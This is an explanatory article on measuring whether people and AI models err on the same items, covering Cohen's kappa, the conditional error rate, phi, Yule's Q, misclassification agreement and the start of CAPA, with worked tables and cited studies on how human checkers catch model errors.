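# Measuring whether people and AI models make mistakes on the same items

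## Why it matters which items a person and a model get wrong

Error consistency measures how much more often two decision makers get the same items wrong than would be expected from their error rates alone. An item is one question, image, case or document that both of them judge. Vision researchers introduced the measure to compare people with image classifiers, and others now apply it to language models. It is useful when a person checks an AI model's work, because a checker who would have made the same mistake as the model is likely to miss it.

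Suppose a model gets 10% of items wrong and the person checking it would get 20% wrong answering alone. The usual estimate of the error rate after checking is the product of the two rates, or 2%. This assumes that the person corrects the model on every item they would have got right themselves and never spoils a correct answer. Above all, it assumes that the errors are independent, so that the person would be right on 80% of the items the model misses, just as on the items it gets right. If the items the model misses are harder for people too, the 2% estimate is too low.

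### The two-by-two table

To see whether the multiplication holds, an evaluator has both parties answer the same items separately, scores every answer as right or wrong, and counts four outcomes. With 1,000 items and independent errors, the counts in the example would be these:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| **Model wrong** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
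| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 20 items in the cell where both are wrong are the joint errors. The totals in the margins, which are all that two accuracy figures provide, do not fix that number. It could be anything from 0 to 100. Here are two other pairs with exactly the same accuracies as the first:

| Items out of 1,000 | Independent errors | Little overlap | Much overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
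| Both right | 720 | 705 | 780 |
| Only the model wrong | 80 | 95 | 20 |
| Only the person wrong | 180 | 195 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 5 | 80 |

The person in the pair with little overlap could catch 95 of the model's 100 errors, while the person in the pair with much overlap could catch 20. Yet the second person agrees with the model more often (both right or both wrong), on 860 items compared with 710. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that a check is working. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) makes the same point about hospitals. Of two models that are each right on 90% of cases, one may fail on the cases that clinicians also get wrong, while the other gets those cases right. The paper proposes that each hospital fill in the four cells using its own cases before it adopts a model.

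Their worked example uses invented figures to show how to read the result. In an audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). The observed rate of 1.5% is 2.1 times that. It is based on only 15 cases, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.9% to 2.5%, is still above 0.71%.

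Real data can depart this far from independence. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested several language models on 160 short puzzles and 120 people on 40 of those puzzles each. Each puzzle describes two events and offers two explanations of how the first led to the second. People chose correctly 78.8% of the time. Their accuracy was 82.5% on the puzzles that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on the puzzles it got wrong.

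These averages imply that the model missed about 17 puzzles, or 10.6%, so the two error rates are very close to the 10% and 20% in the opening example. Multiplying them gives an expected joint error rate of a little over 2% of answers, but the actual rate works out to about 5.5%. Seventeen puzzles are too few to support a general estimate, and the dataset deliberately includes puzzles whose two explanations are hard to tell apart. Still, relying on the two accuracies here would have underestimated the joint errors by more than half.

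### Why errors coincide

Software engineers encountered the multiplication assumption decades before anyone used a language model. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. This should make the system very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program without discussing it with one another, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, that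 number would have been about 126, a figure that follows from the test statistic they report.

Contact between the students does not explain the result, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved versions from both universities. More than one programmer made the same mistake in a task that involved deciding whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot the second case. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

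Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran a similar experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students, reported in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tested 48 agent-written versions of the same program and counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Using several versions still helped, though less than it would have if their errors had been independent. On average, a single version failed on 387 of the million inputs and a majority vote among three failed on 131. About two thirds of all possible trios never failed.

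Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already supplied a theory of such coincidences, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, restates it for AI systems that check one another's code. The idea is to give each item its own probability of error. Let m(x) be the chance that the model is wrong on item x, and h(x) the chance that the person is. Suppose that on any single item the two err independently, so that the chance of a joint error there is m(x) times h(x). Averaged over all the items, this gives

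P(both wrong) = average of m(x) × average of h(x) + Cov(m(x), h(x)).

The covariance corrects the naive estimate, which is the product of the averages. The covariance is positive when items that are harder for the model also tend to be harder for the person.

Errors can overlap through shared difficulty, which means that some items are hard for everyone, even if the person and the model don't influence each other or reason alike. Suppose a fifth of the items are hard, and the model gets 40% of them wrong and the person 60%. On the remaining items, the model is wrong 2.5% of the time and the person 10%. The overall error rates are again 10% and 20%, but the model and the person are both wrong on 24% of the hard items and 0.25% of the easy ones, or 5% of all items. That is two and a half times the 2% expected if their errors were independent.

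Ghanem stresses that independence is therefore a property of a pair on a given range of items. The same reviewer may be independent of one model and closely correlated with another. Having different employers or suppliers doesn't guarantee independence, so it has to be measured. In principle, the covariance can also be negative, when one party is strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, and showed that versions built by deliberately different methods are less likely to fail together.

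There is some reason to hope that people and language models make mistakes on different items. Amoei and colleagues point out that clinicians' mistakes are associated with fatigue and with diagnoses they have seen recently, while a model may change its answer when the same clinical facts appear in a different order. But they call this divergence only plausible. A model trained on human-written text may have learned the rules of thumb that mislead people, and a person and a model can both get an ambiguous case wrong for different reasons.

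### Where the measure came from

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency by combining two older ideas, one of which came from the study of hearing. In 1964 the psychologist David Green argued that a theory of perception should predict a listener's response on each trial. Green called this approach "molecular", in contrast to "molar" work with scores pooled over many trials. Green also expected accuracy to stop being a good way to judge models of perception once the models became advanced. Hearing researchers continued to use the molecular approach. For example, *A profile analysis model* (Berg, 1992) used trial-by-trial responses to estimate how much weight a listener gives to each component of a complex sound.

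The other idea was to correct for chance, which Jacob Cohen did in 1960 with kappa, a coefficient of agreement between two raters who sort the same subjects into categories. Raw agreement is misleading because raters who favour the same categories will often agree by luck. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects even though their ratings are completely unrelated. Likewise, in the first table above, the person and the model are both right or both wrong on 740 of the 1,000 items, although their errors are independent.

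Geirhos and colleagues applied Cohen's kappa (κ) to right/wrong scores for people and image classifiers that had seen the same pictures. κ is 0 when the two agree as often as their accuracies predict, and 1 when they miss exactly the same items. The researchers call this measure "error consistency", though they concede that the name is slightly inaccurate because κ also counts shared successes. They kept the name because the few errors provide most of the information when both are usually right. In their data, people and classifiers overlapped little more than chance would predict. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of visual grouping, found that the strongest recent models have a higher κ with people than two people have with each other on average.

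### The strategy question and the checking question

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to find out whether two decision makers use the same strategy, meaning the same procedure for getting from input to answer. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because two systems can reach the same score by different means. Comparing errors on individual items provides more information. If a classifier and people both recognised cats by their outlines, both should have trouble with pictures in which the outline is unclear. Similar errors are therefore a necessary condition for a similar strategy, and a κ near zero is evidence against one. This inference holds only if the errors are systematic, because two copies of one procedure whose only mistakes were random slips would also have a κ near zero.

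Similar errors are not enough to show that a person and a model use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list through different steps but always return the same result, so nobody could tell from the output which one was used. Different methods can also fail on the same item because it is hard. For example, a method based on outlines and a method based on texture will both fail on a badly blurred photograph. Two systems can also get the same picture wrong in different ways. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that there is one way to be right and there are many ways to be wrong, and a score of right or wrong does not distinguish among the wrong ones.

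Someone responsible for using a person to check a model's work needs to know how many of the model's errors the checker would share, and the cause of the overlap is secondary. Knight and Leveson took this view of their programs, writing that operationally "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". An error that gets past the checker does the same damage whether the item is hard for everyone or the person and model reason alike. Evidence of similar reasoning also cannot replace a count of the items both get wrong. Clinicians and language models both show anchoring, an excessive attachment to a first impression, but Amoei and colleagues warn that this shared label does not prove that the two fail on the same cases.

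The conditional error rate is the most direct measure of whether a person checking a model would catch its errors. It is the share of the model's errors on which a person answering alone is also wrong. If errors are independent, it equals the person's overall error rate. In Arthur's puzzles, the conditional rate was 52.2%, compared with 21.2% for the person's overall error rate. The conditional rate describes people who have not seen the model's answer, and a reviewer who has seen it may miss a different share of the errors.

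The conditional error rate depends on whose errors are the starting point, while κ is the same either way. In the pair with much overlap, the person shares 80% of the model's errors and the model shares 40% of the person's, but the pair has only one κ. This is one reason a low κ does not by itself mean a good checker. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) advises reading κ together with both accuracies. In an extreme case, the model that is wrong on 10% of items has a checker who is wrong on 40%, independently of the model. Their κ is 0, and the checker shares 40% of the model's errors. If the checker is instead an expert who is wrong on only 2% of items, all of which the model also misses, κ rises to about 0.31. But the expert shares just 20% of the model's errors and is a much better checker.

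## Computing error consistency and reading the number

Error consistency is computed from the two-by-two table of right and wrong answers. As before, suppose the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items and the person on 200. This time they are both wrong on 59 items, compared with the 20 expected if their errors were independent.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 759 | 141 | 900 |
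| **Model wrong** | 41 | 59 | 100 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

### The calculation

Observed agreement is the share of items that both parties get right or both get wrong. Here it is (759 + 59)/1,000 = 0.818. Two different wrong answers to the same item count as agreement, a limitation that other measures address.

Expected agreement is what two parties with these accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. If p1 and p2 are the accuracies, both parties are right on a share p1·p2 of the items and both are wrong on a share (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so

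expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

κ is the excess of observed over expected agreement, divided by the excess that complete agreement would produce:

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.818 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.30.

The pair has therefore covered 30% of the distance from chance agreement to complete agreement.

It is also possible to go straight from the counts to κ. Let a be the number of items both get right, b the number only the person gets wrong, c the number only the model gets wrong, and d the number both get wrong. Then

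κ = 2(ad − bc)/[(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)].

Published versions of this formula can differ, so it is safer to test one on a table whose κ is known before using it. The pairwise kappa in Kuncheva and Whitaker's *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (2003), for example, has a slightly different denominator. It matches Cohen's κ when the two error rates are equal, but here it gives 0.312.

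When there are several people, Geirhos and colleagues compute κ between the model and each person, then average the results. *More Accurate, Less Human* instead compares the model once with the share of people who got each item right. If seven out of ten people recognised a picture, a model that also recognised it gets an agreement score of 0.7 for that picture, and a model that failed gets 0.3. The two methods' results differed by at most 0.013 across the 45 models in that study. The κ for each person is still worth keeping if those people will be checkers, because people vary. Among the study's ten observers, κ between two people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

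### From κ to the share of errors a checker would also make

Someone planning a check needs the conditional error rate, which is the share of the model's errors where the person is also wrong. In the table, this is 59 out of 100, or 59%. If their errors were independent, it would be 20%. Many publications report κ and the two accuracies without the table, but readers can calculate the conditional error rate from those three numbers.

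Let m be the model's overall error rate, h the person's, and J the share of items on which both are wrong. Only the model is wrong on a share m − J and only the person on a share h − J. The two agree on everything else, so observed agreement is 1 − m − h + 2J. If the errors were independent, J would equal mh, which makes expected agreement 1 − m − h + 2mh. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves 2(J − mh). Putting this into the definition of κ gives

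κ = 2(J − mh)/(m + h − 2mh),

and solving for J gives

joint error = mh + κ(m + h − 2mh)/2.

The quantity J − mh is the covariance that appeared in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. κ is therefore a rescaled covariance, as *More Accurate, Less Human* also shows. In the running example, the joint error is 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.26/2 = 0.059. Dividing by the model's error rate gives the figure the checker needs:

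conditional error rate = h + κ(m + h − 2mh)/(2m) = 0.20 + 0.39 = 0.59.

The first term is the person's overall error rate. The second is the increase due to the overlap, with the model's error rate in the denominator. The same κ can therefore mean much more overlap on the model's errors when the model is rarely wrong.

The calculation also works in reverse. The error rates in Arthur's puzzles correspond to a κ of about 0.24, which doesn't look alarming by itself.

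The conversion requires κ and both error rates to come from the same items. It doesn't work with a κ averaged over several sets of items if accuracy differs between the sets. The model-vs-human benchmark, a collection of distorted pictures that both people and vision models have classified, reports such an average. According to Klein and colleagues, its final score averages κ over people, then over strengths of distortion, then over kinds of distortion. The same κ corresponds to a different number of joint errors in each condition, so an evaluator has to convert each condition separately and then add up the joint errors.

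### How unequal accuracies cap κ

Joint errors cannot outnumber the errors of the more accurate party. In the running example there can be at most 100. If the person missed every item that the model missed, along with 100 others, the two would still disagree on those 100. Observed agreement would be 0.9 and κ would be (0.9 − 0.74)/0.26 = 0.615. Geirhos and colleagues give the general rule: observed agreement can be no higher than 1 − |p1 − p2|. In terms of error rates, when the model is the more accurate party,

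highest possible κ = 2m(1 − h)/(m + h − 2mh).

κ also has a lower limit. If the person answered correctly every item the model got wrong, observed agreement would be 0.7 and κ would be −0.15. So although κ nominally runs from −1 to 1, here it can only range from −0.15, when the person shares none of the model's errors, to 0.615, when the person shares them all. The full range from −1 to 1 is possible only if both parties are right on exactly half the items. Klein and colleagues write that equal accuracies are enough, but two parties who are each wrong on 20% of the items cannot go below −0.25, though they can reach 1.

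The range becomes narrower as the model improves. The next table keeps the person's error rate at 20% and varies the model's.

| Model's error rate | Possible range of κ | Conditional error rate if κ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.25 to 1.00 | 28% |
| 10% | −0.15 to 0.62 | 33% |
| 5% | −0.09 to 0.35 | 43% |
| 2% | −0.04 to 0.15 | 73% |
| 1% | −0.02 to 0.08 | κ cannot be this high |

When the model is wrong on 2% of items, κ cannot exceed about 0.15, and a κ of 0.10 already means that the person shares about 73% of the model's errors. A low κ therefore does not show that the person avoids an accurate model's errors. The verbal labels that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, based on their personal opinion, would make a low κ even more misleading. Values from 0 to 0.20 are labelled "slight" agreement, so this person would get that label even if they shared every one of the model's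 errors.

Rounding κ to two decimal places also loses too much precision when a model is accurate. For the model that is wrong on 2% of items, a difference of 0.01 in κ changes the conditional error rate by 5.3 percentage points, compared with only 1.3 points at a 10% error rate.

Geirhos and colleagues say that κ "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". Their plots can make the limits on κ look looser than they are for a particular pair of accuracies, because they show the highest κ possible at each level of expected agreement, and several pairs can produce the same expected agreement. For example, an expected agreement of 0.74 permits a κ of 1 if both parties are wrong on about 15% of items, but not if one is wrong on 10% and the other on 20%. The limit for a particular pair therefore has to be calculated from both accuracies.

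Differences in accuracy can also distort the comparison with a human-human baseline, the κ between two people on the same items. Suppose a second person is wrong on 20% of items, like the first, and shares 59% of the first person's errors. Their κ is 0.49. The model in the running example also shares 59% of its errors with the first person, but their κ is only 0.30. The gap comes entirely from the model's greater accuracy. Klein and colleagues found that in the model-vs-human data, two people tended to be closer in accuracy than a person and a model. These accuracy differences alone would lead us to expect a higher κ between people.

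*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best scores that any model could get on this benchmark. The highest possible average κ with people is 0.674, and it requires an accuracy of 0.67, which is below people's average of 0.72. As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its highest possible κ approaches 0. A falling κ on such a benchmark may therefore mean only that models have got better at the task.

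A difference in accuracy caps κ, which *More Accurate, Less Human* overlooks when it argues that accuracy and κ can vary independently. People recognised 71.9% of the silhouettes in the study, so a model that recognised 95% could not have a κ above 0.24 with them, well below the average of 0.49 between two people. Some of the gap between accurate models and people in such data may therefore be unavoidable.

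One response is to rescale κ. Klein and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Safak that tries to remove the influence of accuracy by placing κ between its theoretical limits. When κ is positive and the model errs less often than the person, dividing κ by its cap shows how far the conditional error rate lies from its value under independence towards 100%. In the running example, 0.30/0.615 is 0.49, so the conditional error rate lies 49% of the way from 20% to 100%. For the 2% model with a κ of 0.10, the figure is 66%. The rescaled number puts the two cases in the right order for a checker, but the evaluator needs both accuracies to calculate it and could just as easily calculate the conditional error rate.

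### κ as a rate of copying

Klein and colleagues offer another way to interpret κ. They imagine that the person copies the model's score, right or wrong, on some randomly chosen items and errs independently on the rest. Their first proposition is that κ equals the probability of copying when the person and the model are equally accurate.

For example, suppose a person and a model are each wrong on 20% of items, and the person copies the model's answer with probability 0.30. In the other 70% of cases, the person answers independently and has a 20% chance of being wrong. When the model is wrong, the person is therefore also wrong 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44% of the time, so both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.44 = 8.8% of all items. Putting these figures into the formula for κ gives 0.30.

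The second proposition extends this to unequal accuracies by adding a mismatch factor f:

κ = copying probability × f, where f = (1 − Σ P1(y)²)/(1 − Σ P1(y)P2(y)).

P1 and P2 are the shares of right and wrong scores of the two parties, the sums run over those two outcomes, and party 1 is the one whose scores are copied. If a is that party's error rate, the factor becomes

f = 2a(1 − a)/(m + h − 2mh).

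If the person copies the model, f is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69, and the copying probability is 0.30/0.69 = 0.43. If the model copies the person, f is 1.23 and the copying probability is 0.24. Both probabilities come from the same table and the same κ, so anyone making a claim about copying has to say who copies whom.

The table also gives the copying probability without the factor. The person is wrong on 59% of the items the model misses and on 15.7% of the items it gets right (141 of 900). The difference, 43 percentage points, is the probability that the person copies the model, because independent errors are equally common in both groups of items and only copying can produce a difference. The conditional error rate of 59% is higher than the copying probability because it also includes the person's independent errors.

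Klein and colleagues use this account to recommend that researchers choose items on which people are right half the time. If people are the ones being copied, f is then 1, and κ equals the copying probability whatever the model's accuracy. On other items, a model that is more accurate than people may look less similar to them for that reason alone. But κ on these items is still capped at twice the model's error rate, so a model that is wrong on 10% of them can reach at most 0.20. Items on which people are right half the time may also be much harder than those a checker normally sees.

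The copying account also does not explain why the errors overlap. In the earlier example of shared difficulty, κ is 0.23 and the copying probability with the person as copier is one third, although nobody copied. The account cannot be applied to a negative κ, because a probability cannot be negative.

### When there are few errors or none

If both parties are right on every item, there are no errors to compare. Expected agreement is 1, so the formula divides zero by zero and κ is undefined. κ is also undefined if both are wrong on every item.

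If exactly one party is perfect, κ is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy, as Klein and colleagues prove. If the model is always right, for example, the two agree exactly when the person is right, so observed and expected agreement both equal the person's accuracy. This zero is not evidence that the two err independently, because the model made no errors for the person to share. The conditional error rate is undefined in this case, which is more accurate.

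κ can be hard to interpret when either party is nearly perfect. Suppose the model misses one item out of 1,000 and the person misses 200. If the person also misses the item the model missed, κ is 0.008, and if the person gets it right, κ is −0.002. Both values are close to zero, but the conditional error rate (the share of the model's errors that the person also makes) is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

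When both parties are very accurate, a single shared error can change κ a lot. If each misses two items out of 1,000, κ is about 0 when none of the missed items are the same, 0.5 when one is and 1 when both are. The number of items a study needs therefore depends partly on how many errors the parties are likely to make.

### Choosing among measures from the same table

Several other measures use the same four counts. The table below gives their values for the running example and for the model that is wrong on 2% of items, where κ is 0.10. The person is wrong on 20% of items in both cases.

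| Measure | Question it answers | Model wrong on 10% | Model wrong on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | On what share of items do the two have the same score? | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| κ | How far is agreement above chance, relative to complete agreement? | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Phi | How strongly are the right/wrong scores correlated? | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Yule's Q | How much do the person's odds of error rise when the model is wrong, on a scale from −1 to 1? | 0.77 | 0.84 |
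| Conditional error rate | What share of the model's errors would the person also make? | 59% | 73% |
| Joint error | On what share of all items are both wrong? | 5.9% | 1.5% |

κ and phi are lower for the second model than for the first, while Q and the conditional error rate are higher. A team choosing a model by its κ with the checker would conclude that the checker suits the second model better, even though the checker shares a larger fraction of that model's errors. The second model still leaves fewer joint errors because it makes fewer errors overall. But its joint error rate is more than three and a half times the 0.4% predicted by multiplying the two error rates.

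κ corrects raw agreement for chance, but in doing so it makes the result depend on how the errors are divided between the two parties. The following three pairs all agree on 818 out of 1,000 items and share 59 errors:

| Model's error rate | Person's error rate | κ | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 0.29 | 39% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.30 | 59% |
| 6% | 24% | 0.33 | 98% |

κ is lowest for the pair with equal accuracies. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that this is a general pattern: at a given level of observed agreement, κ is lower for two judges who use the categories equally often than for two who don't. This is compatible with the cap, which limits how high κ can go when accuracies differ. For a checker, the more important result is in the last column. κ hardly changes across the three pairs, but the person shares 39% of the model's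 errors in the first and all but one of its 60 errors in the last.

Phi is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to right/wrong scores. It divides the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations:

phi = (J − mh)/√[m(1 − m)h(1 − h)].

Geirhos and colleagues left phi out of their comparison because they considered correlation unsuitable for measuring agreement. This objection is stronger for ratings on a longer scale, where two judges' marks can correlate perfectly even if one judge always gives higher marks. With right/wrong scores, phi can equal 1 only if both judges miss exactly the same items. Phi equals κ when the error rates are equal and is further from zero than κ when they differ, unless both coefficients are zero. Unequal accuracies also cap phi, at 0.67 in the running example.

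Phi also has a link to the copying account: it is the geometric mean of the two copying probabilities (0.43 and 0.24 here).

Two parties can share many errors even when phi is low. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) studied how well people and AI models that can interpret images detect synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, people's correctness was much less correlated with that of any single model (0.26 to 0.34) than the models' correctness was with one another's (0.66 to 0.84). But at the error rates of the running example, a phi of 0.30 would mean that the person also gets wrong 56% of the items the model gets wrong. Whether the correlation is low enough for one to check the other depends on both error rates.

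*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a phi of 0.43 between the misses of two AI-text detectors, Pangram 4 and an open model from the same family, on RAID, one of its test sets. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI-written texts that the open model missed, but only 4% of those the open model identified. Used as a second check, Pangram 4 would catch nearly two thirds of the open model's misses, far fewer than its 4% miss rate on the other texts would suggest. The study excluded Pangram 4 from its estimate of how much web content is AI-written because that estimate assumed independent errors.

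Yule's Q compares odds. In the running example, the person's odds of being wrong are 59 to 41 on the model's errors and 141 to 759 on the other items. The first odds are about 7.7 times the second. Q converts that ratio to a scale from −1 to 1:

Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) = 0.77.

Kuncheva and Whitaker chose Q in earlier work because it was designed for tables of this kind and is simpler to calculate than phi. They note that Q and phi always have the same sign and that phi is never further from zero. Q can reach 1 even when accuracies are unequal, so it is useful for comparing the strength of association across models with different error rates.

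But Q is 1 whenever all of one party's errors are among the other's. It is 1 for a person who shares all of the model's errors and so is useless for checking it. It is also 1 for the expert in the earlier example, who is a very good checker because they share only 20% of the model's errors and make no others.

κ, phi and Q also treat right and wrong symmetrically: if every right score became wrong and every wrong score right, their values would stay the same. A checker has no such symmetry, since a shared error does damage and a shared success does none. Joint error, which Kuncheva and Whitaker call the double-fault measure, counts only shared errors. In their experiments with groups of classifiers, the measures without this symmetry tracked the accuracy of the group's combined decision slightly better.

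κ is more useful than the conditional error rate for asking whether two parties find the same items hard, provided that their accuracies are similar. A study that publishes the four counts lets readers calculate all of these measures, while one that publishes only κ leaves them unable to tell whether 0.10 means that the person shares 28% of the model's errors or 73%.

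## Telling the same wrong answer from different wrong answers

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Whether this matters depends on how the two answers are used. In one common arrangement, the person answers without seeing the model's answer, and every item on which the two answers differ goes to a third party. The third party therefore sees the items where both answers are wrong but different, while identical wrong answers are accepted without review.

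Suppose that in the running example, the two give the same wrong answer on 40 of the 59 joint errors and different wrong answers on the other 19.

| Outcome | Items | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 759 | Passes, correct |
| Only the person wrong | 141 | Goes to the third party |
| Only the model wrong | 41 | Goes to the third party |
| Both wrong, different answers | 19 | Goes to the third party |
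| Both wrong, same answer | 40 | Passes, wrong |

The third party receives 201 items, including 60 of the model's 100 errors. It does not receive the other 40 errors, whereas the conditional error rate would suggest that 59 go unseen. κ does not reflect this difference. Both parties are wrong on 59 items, and κ is 0.30 whether they give the same wrong answer on none of those items or all of them.

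The 19 flagged items can be corrected only if the third party works out the answer from scratch. A third party who just chooses between the two answers will always choose a wrong one. If there is no third party and the person's answer replaces the model's, all 59 items stay wrong. If each item has only two possible answers, the person and the model must give the same answer when both are wrong, so comparing their answers won't reveal any joint errors.

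### The same-wrong-answer rate

The same-wrong-answer rate is the share of joint errors on which both parties give the same wrong answer. Here it is 40/59, or 68%. Multiplying it by the conditional error rate gives the share of the model's errors that a blind check with referral would miss, which is 0.59 × 0.68 = 0.40. Calculating the rate requires an answer key and both parties' answers to the same items, but the person needs to answer each item only once.

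Two parties who pick wrong answers at random will sometimes pick the same one. If an item has k options, k − 1 of them are wrong, and two random wrong picks match with probability 1/(k − 1). With four options this guessing baseline is one third, or about 20 of the 59 joint errors. When the number of options varies, the baseline is the average of 1/(k − 1), best taken over only the items that both parties miss, since these may have more options than the rest.

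This baseline assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true. Test writers often include an option that follows from a common misreading, which will attract both people and models. Some models also favour certain positions in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 chose option D only about 15% of the time on four-option science questions, even after the options had been shuffled. A rate above one third therefore doesn't show that two parties reason alike. The baseline doesn't affect how many errors escape, though, because the 40 shared wrong answers pass the check whatever made them attractive.

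### Misclassification agreement

In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) correct for uneven preferences among wrong answers by applying Cohen's kappa a second time, to the answers given on the items both respondents got wrong. They call the result misclassification agreement. It suits tasks that sort each item into one of a fixed set of categories.

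Suppose the 1,000 items are customer messages, and the person and the model each assign every message to one of four departments. The 59 joint errors might look like this:

| Model's wrong answer | Person: billing | Person: delivery | Person: returns | Person: technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Billing** | 16 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| **Delivery** | 3 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| **Returns** | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
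| **Technical** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| **Total** | 22 | 18 | 13 | 6 | 59 |

Observed agreement is the diagonal, 40/59 = 0.678. For expected agreement, multiply the two totals for each department, add up the products and divide by 59²:

(21 × 22 + 17 × 18 + 12 × 13 + 9 × 6)/59² = 0.281.

Misclassification agreement is then (0.678 − 0.281)/(1 − 0.281) = 0.55.

The correction can hide errors that a checker needs to know about. Suppose the model and the person both sent most unclear messages to "billing", and all 40 of their shared wrong answers were "billing". Suppose also that the model chose billing on 47 of the joint errors and the person on 48. Expected agreement would rise to about 0.66, and misclassification agreement would fall to about 0.05, but the same 40 errors would still go undetected. A low value can therefore mean that both parties tend to choose the same wrong answer.

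The baseline is also flawed when there are few categories. The totals pool messages whose correct departments differ, so the formula includes the chance that a party picks the correct department, which cannot happen on a joint error. With four equally common categories, the formula gives random guessers an expected match rate of a quarter, but they match on a third of joint errors. Their misclassification agreement would therefore be 0.11 instead of 0. For C equally common categories, it would be 1/(C − 1)², which is negligible for 16 categories but 0.25 for three. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating expected agreement separately for each correct category.

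Misclassification agreement needs the same data as the same-wrong-answer rate, with only one answer per item from the person, but its categories must also mean the same thing from item to item. This is a problem for multiple-choice tests, where option B on one question has nothing to do with option B on the next. The measure also uses only the items that both the person and the model got wrong, and there may be few of these. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found it less informative for this reason in picture tests under easy conditions.

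### Class-level error similarity

Class-level error similarity, also from Xu and colleagues, can compare a person's errors with a model's even if the two never judged the same items. It uses records that list the correct category and the wrong one chosen for each error. A company could use it to compare last year's audit of human errors with this year's test of a model.

For each correct category, the evaluator counts how often each party chose each wrong category. Here are invented counts for messages that belong to returns:

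| Wrong answer | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 20 | 30 |
| Delivery | 4 | 10 |
| Technical | 1 | 10 |
| **Total errors** | 25 | 50 |

The evaluator adds 0.5 to every count, including the zero for the correct category, so that a category nobody happened to choose doesn't get a probability of zero. The evaluator then divides each column by its new total to get probabilities. For example, the model's probability for billing is 20.5/27 = 0.76, and the person's is 30.5/52 = 0.59.

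The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two sets of proportions are. It is the mean of each set's divergence from the average of the two. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical sets to 0.69 for sets with nothing in common. Here it is 0.029, so the two parties mistake returns for other departments in much the same proportions.

To combine the categories, Xu and colleagues multiply each category's divergence by the number of errors the two parties made on it and add up the results. They convert this total distance into a similarity:

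class-level error similarity = 1/(1 + total distance).

If all four departments had the counts above, the total distance would be 300 × 0.029 = 8.8 and the similarity would be 0.10. That looks low for two such similar patterns because the weights are raw counts, so the distance grows with the amount of data. With twice as many messages in the same proportions, the similarity would drop to about 0.05. So scores from datasets of different sizes are not comparable unless the evaluator divides the weights by the total number of errors, which would make the score here 0.97.

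A high score doesn't show that the person and the model would miss the same errors. Both may wrongly send messages about returns to billing, but if they misroute different messages, each would catch the other's mistakes. The measure can suggest which confusions to examine, but estimating how many errors both would miss requires having them answer the same items.

### CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which keeps the form of error consistency but changes what counts as agreement. CAPA distinguishes models that give the same wrong answer from models that give different wrong answers, and it can use the probability that a model assigns to each option.

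Let p1(o) and p2(o) be the probabilities that the two parties give to option o. If each party drew its answer at random from these probabilities, they would match on an item with probability Σ p1(o)p2(o), where the sum runs over the options. Observed agreement is the average of this probability over all items.

Chance agreement depends on p̄1 and p̄2, the average probabilities that the two parties give to the correct option:

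chance agreement = p̄1·p̄2 + (1 − p̄1)(1 − p̄2) × average of 1/(k − 1).

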